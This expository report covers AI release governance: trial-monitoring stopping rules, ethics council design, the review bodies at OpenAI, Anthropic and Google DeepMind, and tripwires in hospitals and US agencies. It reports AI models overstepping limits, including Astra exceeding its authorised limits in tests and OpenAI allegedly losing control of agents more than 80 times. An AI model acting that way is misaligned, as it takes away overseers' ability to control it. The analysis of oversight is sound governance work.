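Researchers usually accept that a treatment makes a difference if chance alone would produce a result at least as extreme less than 5 per cent of the time. A board that looks at the results repeatedly is more likely to see such a result by chance. With three evenly spaced looks, each judged at the 5 per cent level, a useless treatment has roughly an 11 per cent chance of appearing to make a difference at least once. A stopping boundary corrects for this by requiring much stronger evidence at the early looks.

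*Antiretroviral effect of lovastatin on HIV-1-infected individuals without highly active antiretroviral therapy* gives one set of limits, based on a common method called O'Brien-Fleming. When participants have completed six months, the probability that chance would produce such a result must be no more than 0.06 per cent. The limit rises to 1.51 per cent at nine months and 4.71 per cent at the end. Together, these limits keep the overall risk of a false positive at about 5 per cent. The researchers set no limit for side effects and left that decision to the board.

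Even when the results cross a boundary, the board still has to decide what to recommend. CHARM, a programme of three trials, compared the drug candesartan with a placebo in 7,599 patients with heart failure. At the fourth interim analysis, after a median follow-up of one year, 260 patients on the drug had died and 339 on the placebo. Pocock recounts in *When (Not) to Stop a Clinical Trial for Benefit* that this 24 per cent reduction in risk crossed the preset boundary of p < 0.001, but the board voted to continue. By the planned end, 886 patients on the drug and 945 on the placebo had died. The reduction had shrunk to 9 per cent, and its p-value of 0.055 just missed the usual standard of 0.05.

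*The data monitoring experience in the Candesartan in Heart Failure Assessment* (Pocock, Wang and colleagues, 2005) explains that the board wanted proof beyond reasonable doubt, of a kind likely to influence how doctors treated patients. Only one of the three trials had reached even the 5 per cent significance level on its own. *The REstart or STop Antithrombotics Randomised Trial (RESTART) after stroke* acknowledges that nobody can define such proof exactly, and gives the trial's board a rough guide of a difference of at least three standard errors, which chance alone would produce about 0.3 per cent of the time.

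Early crossings are also generally suspect, because trials tend to stop early when the results happen to look unusually good. Pocock cites a review of trials that stopped early for benefit, in which the median number of outcome events, such as deaths, was only 66. To reach the 0.1 per cent level, 66 events would have to split at least 46 to 20 between the groups. That is a 57 per cent reduction in risk, which is implausible for most treatments.

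CHARM does not clearly show that the board was right, however. Later analysis suggested that the drug may have prevented more cardiovascular deaths in the first year than afterwards. If so, the early result was partly real, and the board's caution harmed some patients on the placebo.

A trial can also stop when its main condition has not been met. ASCOT compared two blood-pressure treatments in 19,342 patients, with major coronary events as its main outcome. The treatments did not differ significantly on that outcome, but patients on one of them had more strokes. The board debated stopping and decided to wait. Some months later, that group also had a significantly higher death rate, and the trial ended early, though a rule based only on coronary events would have let it continue.

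Boards also have to ask whether the data are complete. *Experience collecting interim data on mortality* describes how the board of a trial called RALES asked researchers to check before each meeting whether every participant was still alive. The checks raised the number of reported deaths by an estimated 5 to 8 per cent at the fourth and fifth analyses. The results crossed the boundary at the fifth, but if investigators had reported every death within 24 hours, as the protocol required, the board might have recommended stopping at the fourth, about six months earlier. A late or partial test report could delay an AI developer's tripwire in the same way.

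### Whether an automatic rule would be safer

Amin and colleagues propose release gates that no manager can bypass. Fixed rules like these address a weakness of councils, which is that people can persuade them to make exceptions. Council members may depend on managers for their jobs and information, and late in a launch most of the people they hear from may want it to go ahead.

CHARM seems to support judgement over rules, but the lesson does not apply directly to AI. Stopping CHARM early would have meant announcing that a treatment saved lives, so continuing was the sceptical choice. When an AI model crosses a tripwire, stopping is the cautious choice, and a council that explains the result away may expose the public to the danger the tripwire was meant to detect.

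Medicine treats harm and benefit differently for a similar reason. The FDA says it is usually appropriate to require less proof to stop a trial for harm than for benefit. In one of the Women's Health Initiative's hormone trials, researchers set a limit in advance on breast cancer cases, so that even a fairly small increase could justify stopping. The trade publication CancerNetwork reports that the board found in May 2002 that cases had crossed that limit. The US government institute in charge then stopped the trial.

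Boards have also used discretion when a treatment appeared to cause harm. *Introduction to Case Studies Showing Harmful Effects of the Intervention* describes a hormone trial in which the risk of blood clots in the veins crossed the stopping boundary. The board advised the researchers to warn participants, change the protocol to reduce the risk and publish the figures, but did not recommend stopping the trial. It could not have done this if crossing the boundary had automatically ended the trial. The equivalent for an AI developer is to add safeguards and continue, which is reasonable if the safeguards work but otherwise evades the tripwire.

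An organisation can get much of the benefit of both a tripwire and a council by letting the tripwire halt work and the council decide when to resume it. The council should also be able to halt work when no tripwire requires it, to cover dangers that nobody listed. Managers could still talk members into lifting a justified halt, but work would remain stopped until they succeeded. Every false alarm would also stop work until the council met, so the council has to be able to meet within days.

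The organisation should also settle in advance who has the final say. *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guideline for writing trial protocols, asks researchers to state who will make the final decision to stop a trial. Some trials make it awkward to ignore the board's advice. In *Impact of tight blood glucose control within normal fasting ranges*, a trial in intensive care, the steering committee could reject the board's advice to stop, but the ethics committee would be told and the board would get a meeting. An AI company could similarly promise to notify a regulator whenever its leaders overrule the council.

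### The choices in designing a council

Schuett and colleagues define an ethics board as a collective body meant to promote an organisation's ethical behaviour, and ask how such a board could reduce risks at companies that develop advanced AI. They divide its design into responsibilities, legal structure, membership, decision-making and resources. They reason from a handful of existing boards and do not measure outcomes, so the effects in the table are probably only tendencies.

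| Design choice | Independence | Knowledge | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsibilities: review each release, or only advise on strategy | Reviewing releases brings the council into conflict with managers more often | Release reviews require technical detail on each model | Release reviews can delay a launch |
| Legal structure: a separate body, or a group of employees | Managers can disband an internal group | Employees understand the company better | A separate body takes longer to get information |
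| Membership: large or small | One conflict of interest matters more in a small group | A large group can cover more fields | A small group reaches agreement more easily |
| Decision-making: how many votes, and who can call a meeting | A company's right to override decisions weakens the council | Outside experts can advise or even vote on a particular case | High voting requirements can prevent any decision |
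| Resources: money, information and outside help | Direct funding gives the company leverage | Paid time lets members study a case properly | Members with little time are hard to assemble quickly |

The council could also check the company's risk management or receive reports from whistleblowers. This adds a layer of protection, but other teams may assess risks less thoroughly if they expect the council to catch their mistakes. That would be especially dangerous with a part-time council that can make only quick checks.

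A council that is a separate legal body can sign a contract with the company that makes the council's decisions binding. When Schuett and colleagues wrote, only Meta's Oversight Board, which rules on content on Facebook and Instagram, had such power in practice. A company that broke the contract would at worst face a legal claim, and the board could not force it to comply. A council without binding powers can publish its objections, or its members can resign, and employees may threaten to leave in support.

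It is also hard to choose members who are both independent and expert. The FDA wants monitoring boards to exclude people with financial ties to the sponsor and usually those with strong views on the treatment. It also warns that defining independence too narrowly can exclude the most knowledgeable researchers, who have often worked with sponsors before. The problem is probably worse for AI companies, because much of the expertise on the most capable models is inside the few companies that build them. To protect members after appointment, Schuett and colleagues recommend that nobody be able to remove them because of the substance of their decisions.

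Voting rules can decide a case, and their effect depends on what happens if the council fails to agree. Suppose a ten-member council needs seven votes to act, and six members think a model is too dangerous to release. The model will be released if the council has to vote to stop it, but held back if the council has to vote to approve it. Schuett and colleagues warn that high voting requirements can bias a board towards inaction, so a company that wants caution should require a vote to release a model rather than a vote to stop it.

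The power to call a meeting matters for the same reason. A council that can meet only when the company asks cannot respond properly to an emergency. Meta's Oversight Board requires at least eight weeks' notice for in-person meetings and normally two days' notice for remote ones. OpenAI released Astra four weeks after first suspecting that it was Critical, so a council that needed eight weeks' notice would have met too late.

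Direct access to evidence may be the council's most important resource. A monitoring board typically gets its figures from an independent statistician, so the sponsor cannot choose which results the board sees. An AI council that relies on slides from the team launching the model lacks this protection. It would need its own analyst with access to the original test results.

### Google's and Axon's councils

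In 2019 Google announced an Advanced Technology External Advisory Council with eight members, which was to meet four times a year and publish a summary of its discussions. Google closed it about a week later. Employees had petitioned against two appointees, the president of a right-wing think tank and the head of a drone company. A third appointee, Alessandro Acquisti, resigned publicly in protest at how Google had set up the council.

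The immediate problem was how Google chose the council's first members. Schuett and colleagues suggest having a formation committee with enough time and expertise choose them, as Meta did for its Oversight Board. Better appointments might have saved the council, but it was also legally weak because Google could close it as soon as it became an embarrassment.

Axon, which makes Tasers and other police equipment, had an AI and Policing Technologies Ethics Board for three years. In June 2022, nine of its eleven members resigned after the company announced plans for Taser-equipped drones in schools without consulting the board. The board had done some work, including publishing two annual reports, but its decision rights were weak because it could not make Axon consult it before announcing a product. It officially met only twice a year, with informal contact in between, so it was poorly placed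 to catch a plan that the company did not bring to it.

The members made the dispute public by resigning, but they also gave up whatever influence they had. Later that year Axon announced a new council to give feedback on a limited number of products. An enforceable duty to consult the original board would have dealt with the fault more directly, but Axon could still have gone ahead over the board's objections unless the board also had the power to block the plan.

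## The councils of AI developers and what they have decided

Axon's ethics board could not influence a plan that the company never showed it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind reduce the risk of leaving reviewers uninformed by specifying in writing who receives a model's test results before a release. At OpenAI, the chief executive then decides. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated officer decide together, and at Google DeepMind, an internal council decides for at least some models.

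### OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group

OpenAI's framework of April 2025 sets out the steps between testing a model and releasing it. Staff send the results of their automated tests to the Safety Advisory Group in a Capabilities Report. If the group finds that the model has crossed a threshold, staff prepare a Safeguards Report, which lists the ways the planned release could lead to severe harm, the safeguards against each, the evidence that they work and the risk that remains. The group then recommends the release, asks for more testing, or proposes stronger safeguards or a more limited release.

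The final decision belongs to OpenAI's chief executive or their designate. The company's leaders also appoint the group's members, for one-year terms, and its chair, whose decision is final within the group. A member who often objects to releases could therefore lose their seat within a year without being dismissed. Leaders can also decide without the group, because the framework does not allow the group to "filibuster". This prevents a slow group from delaying an urgent fix, but a leader could use the same clause to bypass the group before a contested launch.

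The group can decide on its own whether the framework covers a model when this is unclear, and it can order expensive studies that leaders might prefer to avoid. Under the framework, its recommendations should be "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing severe risks. That is reasonable advice to a safety team, but it makes the group responsible for limiting disruption to the business as well as danger.

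It is less clear who now writes the reports. OpenAI's first framework created a Preparedness team alongside the advisory group, according to AGORA's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), an entry in a database of AI policy documents. In August 2026 OpenAI dissolved the team and divided its duties among other groups, according to OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), an AI-generated summary in a database of incidents. The effect on the reports depends on which groups took over the work. A security team can test a model at some distance from the people who built it, whereas a research team might be testing a model it helped build. The advisory group would have trouble correcting a biased report, because it mostly sees what staff send it. It can ask outside experts for an opinion on the evidence but does not have to.

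### OpenAI's board committee, and the word "may"

The Safety and Security Committee sits above the executives and is made up of directors of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit organisation that controls the company. Its chair is Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, whom the Associated Press profiled in *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel* (O'Brien, 2025). Under the 2025 framework, the committee can review decisions and demand reports, and the full board can reverse a decision. Agreements that OpenAI made with the attorneys general of California and Delaware in October 2025 go further, letting the committee require safeguards, including halting a release.

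The committee therefore oversees releases and can block one, but the framework does not require its consent, so a release goes ahead if the committee does nothing. The committee also depends on executives and staff to tell it about a problem in time. Kolter declined to tell O'Brien whether the committee had ever halted or changed a release, citing the confidentiality of its proceedings.

OpenAI's more recent documents give leaders more discretion. In its statement of 18 November 2026 on managing risk, OpenAI wrote that determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group and that the board committee oversees them. The 2025 framework is stricter, because under it the group receives the reports on every covered deployment. The new wording may only loosely summarise that rule, or it may refer to decisions outside the rule, such as moving a model from research into internal use. But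 if it replaces the rule, leaders can choose which cases the group sees, and they are most likely to withhold those in which they expect an objection.

OpenAI's separate legal compliance document, published in May 2026, is similarly ambiguous. It promises a written justification for accepting a model's risks, informed by recommendations from the advisory group and outside experts, "as available and appropriate". That phrase could apply to the experts alone or to the group as well. The board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary oversees these risks for the European Union. Both that board and the Safety and Security Committee receive major changes to the document "for oversight", which is weaker than approval.

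OpenAI publishes its test findings with each major release, as it promised in *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, and the framework also commits OpenAI to publishing its reasons for the release. OpenAI keeps an internal record of the advisory group's decisions and reasoning, and employees can ask for a summary. The framework does not commit OpenAI to publishing that record, so outsiders usually cannot tell whether leaders followed the group's advice.

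OpenAI also announced a Frontier Risk Council in December 2025. Bloomberg Government described it as an advisory group that would bring experienced cyber defenders into close contact with OpenAI's teams. The company's May 2026 document does not give the council a role in approving releases.

### Anthropic's two deciders, its board and its Trust

Anthropic bases its decisions on Risk Reports, which it publishes every three to six months. Each covers all the company's public models and the riskiest ones it uses internally. The company's own specialists write the report, and colleagues look for gaps and weak methods. Anthropic usually asks trusted outsiders for comments too. The chief executive and an employee called the Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether the assessment is good enough and what it means for development and release. They send the report, their decision and the internal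 criticism to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust only after approving the report.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer approves individual development and release decisions, interprets the policy where its meaning is unclear, checks major contracts against it and proposes changes to it. The officer also receives reports that the company has broken the policy. To limit the conflict of interest, Anthropic lets staff report to an executive who does not work under the officer, and to a director if the complaint is about the officer. The board gets an update on all such reports every quarter.

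For most reports, the board and the Trust learn of a decision that the two executives have already made. Both bodies must explicitly approve a report only when Anthropic's case for going ahead depends heavily on marginal risk, the argument that a model adds little danger because other companies' models already pose the same threat. This veto is sensible, because a company can use that argument to excuse almost any release once its competitors have become careless. However, the policy does not define how heavily the case must depend on the argument before the veto applies, and the executives who want approval are the people best placed to describe its role as minor.

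The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a small group of people with no financial stake in Anthropic. According to the company's 2023 description, the trustees choose their own successors and gain the right to elect a majority of Anthropic's directors over time. They are thus more independent than the members of OpenAI's advisory group, but a large enough majority of shareholders can change the Trust, including its powers, without the trustees' consent.

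Anthropic gave the Trust new powers over outside review on 29 April 2026. The Trust can now require a review of all or part of a Risk Report, and Anthropic needs its approval for the choice of reviewers. Anthropic must also brief the trustees regularly. The reviewers must be experts in testing AI for dangerous abilities, with no financial interest in the company and no close personal ties to anyone there. Their organisation's success must not depend entirely on AI companies continuing to hire it.

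Anthropic gives reviewers the report within a week of sending it to the board and the Trust, with only the redactions the law requires. It asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. The reviewers assess the reasoning, say where they disagree and judge whether the company was right to withhold material from the public version. A review requested by the Trust can be private.

Anthropic must commission a review, even if no one requests it, when a report covers a model that has crossed the automated-research threshold and the public version omits information that matters to the overall risk. The board, the Trust, the chief executive or the Responsible Scaling Officer can each declare that the omitted information matters. The Trust can therefore force a review even if the executives consider the omissions trivial.

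A reviewer cannot stop a model's release, though, and the executives have already approved the report by the time the review begins. If they don't wait for the review, its criticism may come out after the release. Anthropic says it will try to have reviews finished before the board and the Trust consider a report, and may later require this. The Trust also has no formal veto over changes to the policy that contains its new powers. The board approves those changes in consultation with the Trust, so the trustees' best protection against losing the powers is the directors they have elected.

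Anthropic publishes the reports with some parts removed, and since July 2026 it has had to disclose each removal. At least 200 employees receive the complete text, which makes it riskier for executives to publish a misleading version. About once a year, an outside firm checks whether the company followed its own procedures, but not whether its decisions were right. In October 2024, Anthropic reported that it had finished one round of tests three days late and that some tests had left out basic methods of drawing out a model's abilities. These faults were small, and the company itself judged that they posed little risk.

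### Google DeepMind's two councils

Google DeepMind described two internal councils in *Taking a responsible path to AGI* (2025), a post about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as capable as people at most mental tasks. The Responsibility and Safety Council reviews research, projects and partnerships against Google's published principles for AI. Its chairs were Lila Ibrahim, the chief operating officer, and Helen King, who led the company's work on responsibility. The AGI Safety Council, led by the company's co-founder Shane Legg, studies the risks of more powerful systems and recommends precautions.

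Before a release decision, people outside the team that built the model test it. They share only general findings with the builders and keep the questions secret, so that nobody can train the model to pass. According to the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, a short public document about the model, the Responsibility and Safety Council reviewed the results and made the release decisions. The council formally has more power than OpenAI's advisory group because it made the decisions itself.

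The company's safety framework is less specific. Its second version, from February 2025, required bodies "such as" the two councils, or a compliance council in the wider company, to approve the response plan when a model reached an early-warning threshold. The third version lets the company choose which body judges the safety case for a model at a critical level. Google DeepMind appears not to have published how it appoints members of either council, how they vote, or whether Google's executives can overrule them. It is therefore unclear whether the council that made the release decisions was independent of the product teams or consisted of the executives who would have made those decisions without it.

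The table compares the bodies at the three companies.

| Body | Power over a release | Who appoints its members | What the company publishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | Advises | OpenAI's leaders, for one year | Test findings and reasons for release, but not the group's own record |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Oversees and can block | The Foundation's board, from its directors | Little, because proceedings are confidential |
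| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer | Decides with the chief executive | Not specified in the policy | Risk Reports with some parts removed |
| Anthropic's board | Oversees; must approve if marginal risk is a major argument | The Trust and shareholders elect directors | Risk Reports, but no separate record of the board's decisions |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Oversees and can require outside review; same veto as the board | Existing trustees | Outside reviews, unless private |
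| Google DeepMind's Responsibility and Safety Council | Decided the release of at least one major model | Not published | A short statement in the model card |
| Google DeepMind's AGI Safety Council | Advises; could approve response plans under the 2025 framework | Not published | No regular record |

### Which decisions councils have made

Companies have credited a few decisions to a council by name. In the system card for its o3 and o4-mini models, published in April 2025, OpenAI reported that its Safety Advisory Group had reviewed the tests and determined that neither model reached the High level. In August 2025 the group considered gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights OpenAI planned to publish. The company had trained a copy to be as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity, and the group concluded that even this copy did not reach High. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee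 reviewed the safety assessment of an earlier model, o1, in 2024.

All these decisions, including Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro, were followed by a release. The models may well have been safe enough, but we can learn little from these decisions about what a council would do if the evidence suggested that a model due for launch was unsafe.

Executives have publicly explained the decisions to slow down. In a December 2026 essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained the company's six-week training delay. ANI's *Anthropic Delays New AI Model Training To Boost Safety and Security* reports that the company wants to protect the next model's weights better and improve its alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches what its developers intend. Anthropic may extend the delay if it is not satisfied by January. It has also begun waiting 14 days before it uses a significantly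 more capable model to improve later ones. Its policy lets the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer take such steps without a board or Trust vote. The board or the Trust may have pressed for these steps, but they are publicly attributed to Amodei.

OpenAI's August slowdown is similar. Pachocki, the chief scientist, spoke for the company in The Next Web's report. The framework assigned the Safety Advisory Group to review the evidence that Astra might be Critical, so the group probably took part. But OpenAI presented the conclusion as its own, so the slowdown is weak evidence that the group can restrain the company.

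### The shelved release of GPT-6.1 Astra

GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest case of OpenAI keeping a finished product from the public. OpenAI had planned to release the model in October 2026, but on 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported that the company had shelved the plan (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits. OpenAI confirmed in a November statement that it was still holding the model back.

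No public account seems to name the person or body that decided. The chief executive may have agreed with advice from the Safety Advisory Group against the release, or acted before the group gave any advice, or the board committee may have insisted. All three possibilities are consistent with OpenAI's rules and with what happened next, but only the last would show a council stopping a launch that executives wanted.

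The test result was at least the kind of evidence the group exists to judge. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards against the model itself, as well as against malicious users, when a model has dangerous abilities. One way to meet this requirement is to show that the model consistently follows instructions and stays within them. A model that exceeds its authority undermines that argument even if its other abilities have not changed.

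The shelving is good evidence that OpenAI can give up a launch date after a bad result, but not that its councils work. OpenAI could easily settle that question by publishing a sentence with the date and the group's recommendation, which would reveal nothing useful to an attacker.

### GPT-4 in India

An earlier case shows that a company can bypass a council that has the power to approve releases. Microsoft and OpenAI needed approval from their joint Deployment Safety Board before releasing a new model. In 2022, without the board's approval, Microsoft tested a version of its Bing search engine in India that used an early form of GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released.

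Kevin Roose's *OpenAI Insiders Warn of a 'Reckless' Race for Dominance* (New York Times, 2024) made the case public. Roose's source was Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who had heard about the test from others. Microsoft first denied that the test had used an OpenAI model, then acknowledged that it had and that the board had not reviewed the test beforehand. That admission makes the lack of review fairly certain, but the details depend on people who had left OpenAI or fallen out with its leaders.

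*The Secrets and Misdirection Behind Sam Altman's Firing From OpenAI* (Keach Hagey, Wall Street Journal, 2025) describes how OpenAI's directors learned of the breach. An employee stopped one of them in a corridor after a six-hour board meeting and asked about it. According to Hagey, neither Sam Altman nor Greg Brockman had mentioned the breach during the meeting. She also reports that Altman told directors the joint board had approved three additions to GPT-4, and that when Helen Toner, a director, asked for proof, she found that it had approved only one.

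The joint board had stronger formal powers than OpenAI's current advisory group, but they did not help because Microsoft could release the model to users without the board's approval. A written right of approval needs a step that enforces it. A developer could set its release software to block a new model until the council has recorded its consent, much as Control Room cuts off a research job that has lost its permission. The council's chair could also report directly to the directors, so that they would not depend on executives to tell them about a breach. Neither measure would stop a determined chief executive, but both would make it hard to skip the council by accident or to conceal it afterwards.

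### Whether insiders can judge their employer's products

At all three companies, employees both write the assessment and make the decision. Many of them hold shares that could rise in value if a launch succeeds, and they work alongside the people whose product they are judging. Even an honest reviewer in that position may give an ambiguous result the benefit of the doubt. Kumari notes in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* that much of the testing also remains inside the companies.

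California's attorney general makes a harsher version of this complaint in a lawsuit filed on 16 November 2026. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and kept running experiments despite evidence that its safeguards were too weak. It attributes this to a culture that put growth ahead of safety, and cites an admission by OpenAI that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. No court has tested the allegations. In the Associated Press report *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), an OpenAI spokesman said the suit singled the company out for a problem every major AI laboratory had identified. He pointed to the technical and independent reports the company had published and the safeguards it had strengthened since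 July.

The usual argument for using insiders is that outsiders lack access and speed. Within days of the worrying tests, OpenAI concluded that Astra might be Critical. An outside panel could not have done that if it first had to get clearance, learn how the tests worked and agree on a text. Employees also hear about odd results in conversation long before anyone writes a report.

Access is a weaker argument than speed for excluding outsiders, because the company controls it. Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* reports that when OpenAI admitted four outside groups in November 2026, researchers complained that the assessors could talk to few employees and could not read internal messages. A company that restricts what outsiders can see cannot fairly exclude them for knowing too little. Insiders can also know less than the argument implies.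 According to California's complaint, OpenAI learned of the July break-in only when Hugging Face told it, days later, so the Safety Advisory Group could not have reviewed the incident before then.

Speed is an advantage mainly when stopping work. A team that sees an agent escape has to act within minutes, and nobody needs an outsider's permission to pause. A release can usually wait a few weeks, unless the model or an update fixes an urgent danger. The conflict of interest is also greatest at release, because insiders have a commercial interest in approving their own product and act against that interest when they halt it. It therefore makes sense to let employees stop work on their own authority and to require an outside opinion before they release the most dangerous models.

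Anthropic is closest to this arrangement. Its Trust can already choose the reviewers, and the company would only have to wait about 30 days for their comments before a release. OpenAI's board committee could demand an outside review under its existing power to require safeguards. ANI reports that Amodei went further and called for compulsory testing by governments or third parties, with authorities able to block a model whose risks are unacceptable. That would take the final decision away from people the developer employs or appoints, but a regulator would still need staff who understand the tests and could respond before the next model was released.

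## Tripwires and councils in organisations that use AI built by others

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind judge models that they built and can retrain. A hospital, bank or ministry that buys a finished AI product usually cannot see the training data or the weights, and it lacks the access and specialists to run most capability evaluations. The supplier may also change the product after the sale. But the buyer sees things the supplier does not, such as which patients the tool missed, who complained, and whether staff still check its answers.

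Organisations can test a model even when their access to it is limited. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), the White House memorandum known as M-25-21, tells American agencies that cannot inspect a model to query it and observe the answers, or to give the supplier test data and get the results back. Querying is safer, because a supplier that holds the test data could train on it. A bank described in *Scaling AI with Adaptive Governance* (Lanzolla, Pagani and Tucci, 2026) ran 100 existing client files through each new lending model. Managers who knew the clients compared the model's recommendations with their own, and the bank approved the model only after understanding the disagreements. A hospital could do the same with old patient records.

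### What a using organisation can watch

Falling accuracy is the most direct trigger. An unchanged model can become less accurate when the people it deals with change, or when staff change how they record those people's details. Engineers call this data drift. Average accuracy can also stay high while the model fails for a small group, so the organisation has to compare error rates between groups of patients, customers or applicants.

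An organisation can count overridden recommendations sooner than errors, because it doesn't have to wait to find out who was right. If staff start rejecting more of the tool's advice, the tool may have become less reliable. If they almost never reject its advice, they may have stopped checking it.

A supplier update should trigger new tests before anyone relies on the new version. M-25-21 defines a "significant modification" as a change to an AI application, or to how people use it, that makes earlier tests misleading. This includes new uses, which are easy to overlook because they require no purchase. For example, staff might take a tool approved for summarising medical notes and start using it to draft advice for patients going home. AI Forum New Zealand's *Anticipate and Govern Emerging AI Use Cases* recommends keeping a register of such uses and deciding in advance when to pause or reassess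 them.

An organisation can learn of a problem from incidents elsewhere before it has failures of its own, if someone tells it about them. Its contract should therefore require the supplier to report serious failures at other customers, give notice of updates, and let the organisation go back to the previous version.

### A worked example: a tool that flags deteriorating patients

The numbers in this example are invented. A large hospital buys a tool that reads vital signs and laboratory results and alerts a nurse when a patient seems likely to need intensive care or suffer a cardiac arrest. For the first several months, the hospital records the alerts without showing them to anyone. In an average month, 100 patients deteriorate. Nurses, who calculate a risk score by hand after each round of observations, spot 70 of them in time. The tool spots 80 but issues 400 alerts. The hospital then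 switches the alerts on, and nurses stop calculating scores.

The hospital's AI committee then considers how the plan could fail. In its most worrying scenario, the supplier changes how the tool treats missing laboratory results, and the tool starts failing to flag patients who have just had surgery. The nurses notice the problem late because they have come to depend on the alerts.

The hospital's signpost is the number of deteriorating patients whom the tool missed, which does not depend on how well nurses treat the others. The share missed becomes misleading once nurses act on the alerts. Suppose that 100 patients would deteriorate without early treatment, and the tool flags 80 of them. If early treatment prevents 30 of those 80 from deteriorating, the records show only 70 deteriorations, including the 20 that the tool missed. The miss rate seems to have risen from 20 to 29 per cent, although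 the tool is as good as before, and its 30 successes look like false alarms.

The committee sets the trigger at 30 missed patients in a month, the number the nurses missed without the tool. If a sound tool misses an average of 20 a month, and the misses follow a Poisson distribution (the standard model for counts of independent events), it will reach 30 by chance in about 2 per cent of months, or roughly once in four years. If an update raises the average to 35, the hospital has an 82 per cent chance of reaching the trigger in the first month and a 97 per cent chance within two.

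A hospital a fifth of the size could not use the same rule. It would expect 4 misses a month, and a proportionate trigger of 6 would go off by chance about one month in five. It would have to add up five months of results, or pool its data with other hospitals that use the tool. Large hospitals have the same difficulty when they check whether the tool's error rate is different for a small group of patients.

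When the count reaches 30, the head of nursing must bring back scoring by hand the same day. The alerts stay on at first because, if the tool is sound, switching it off would mean about ten more missed patients a month. An analyst then has three days to run the records from the silent trial through the current version of the tool. If it now misses patients it used to flag, the head of nursing switches the alerts off, because nurses who trust the tool are reassured when it gives no alert.

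This fallback works only if the hospital has kept it ready. Nurses who have not calculated a score for two years will be slow and make mistakes, and the hospital may have cut staff because it assumed the tool saves time. Each ward therefore scores by hand one day a month, and the hospital keeps a list of extra staff it can call in.

The committee must meet within five days to decide whether to restart the alerts, which stay off unless it votes to restore them. Its members are the medical director, a senior ward nurse, a patient-safety officer, a data analyst and a patients' representative. The manager who bought the tool can give evidence but has no vote. Before restoring the alerts, the committee requires an explanation from the supplier and a month of silent running with fewer than 25 missed patients. A repaired tool would pass that test about 84 per cent of the time, compared with about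 3 per cent for one that still missed 35 patients a month.

The hospital could set its other triggers as follows, again with invented numbers.

| Trigger | Condition | First action |
|---|---|---|
| Unequal errors | 30 missed patients in five months in a group where the hospital expects 20 | Score that group by hand |
| Ignored alerts | Nurses answer fewer than 85 per cent of alerts in a month | Review the alert level and staffing within a week |
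| Supplier update | Any change to the model or to the data it reads | Keep the old version until the new one has passed a test on saved records |
| New use | Anyone proposes to use the score for another decision, such as who gets an intensive care bed | Wait for the committee to approve a separate trial |
| Incident elsewhere | The supplier or another hospital reports a serious failure | Look for the same fault within two days |

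### Governance boards and stop-use duties in American agencies

M-25-21, which Russell Vought issued in April 2025 as director of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), requires federal agencies to set up a council and to stop using AI under certain conditions. Each large agency had 90 days to convene an AI governance board, chaired by an official at about the level of deputy secretary, with the agency's chief AI officer as vice-chair. The board must include people responsible for cybersecurity, budgets, law, privacy and civil rights.

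The duty to stop covers "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Agencies must presume that certain listed uses are high-impact, including assessing patients' risk, so a federal hospital's deterioration alert would probably qualify. By 3 April 2026, agencies had to have minimum practices in place for each high-impact use, including testing before deployment, an impact assessment reviewed by an uninvolved colleague, continued monitoring, and a way for people to appeal. An agency must "safely discontinue" any high-impact use that does not meet these requirements.

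This tripwire responds to missing precautions more than to bad results. Vought also requires a plan for discontinuing high-impact AI that performs below "an appropriate level", but lets agencies decide what that level is. The boards have less power than the seniority of their chairs implies. The chief AI officer can waive a practice in writing if following it would increase overall risk or unacceptably impede critical work, and can exempt a small pilot. Agencies must also let trained officials at the lowest appropriate level accept the risk of individual tools.

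Some agencies stopped using tools when the deadline came. FedScoop questioned 28 agencies for *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*. The Department of Labor said it had paused or discontinued every noncompliant use. The Department of Veterans Affairs reported on its practices for 90 high-impact uses and took four others out of deployment. NASA said its only high-impact use had proper guardrails, although its own inventory showed that the independent review was not finished. Five departments, including Justice and Homeland Security, neither replied nor published an updated inventory.

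Other agencies reclassified some tools as not high-impact, which meant the minimum practices no longer applied to them. The Department of Energy did this for two Microsoft Copilot assistants, and the Environmental Protection Agency did it for a records system. These decisions may well have been right, because a general writing assistant is seldom the main basis for a decision about someone's rights. But an agency that can reclassify a tool just before a deadline can easily avoid the minimum practices.

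The Small Business Administration had not identified any high-impact uses. *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (FedScoop, 2026) says the agency's inspector general reported in September 2026 that the agency had never convened its governance board. The inspector general also disagreed with managers who did not consider a pilot that flags possibly fraudulent pandemic loans to be high-impact. Under M-25-21, agencies must presume that detecting fraud against government services is high-impact, so the inspector general has the stronger case, though the agency might still have been able to exempt the pilot. A working board could have settled the question before the inspector general raised it. The agency accepted all the inspector general's recommendations.

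It is hard to say how many harmful tools agencies removed because of the duty. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* reports that agencies listed about 3,600 uses for 2025 and had retired roughly 9 per cent of them. But those retirements came before the April deadline, and agencies also retire tools that are useless or out of date.

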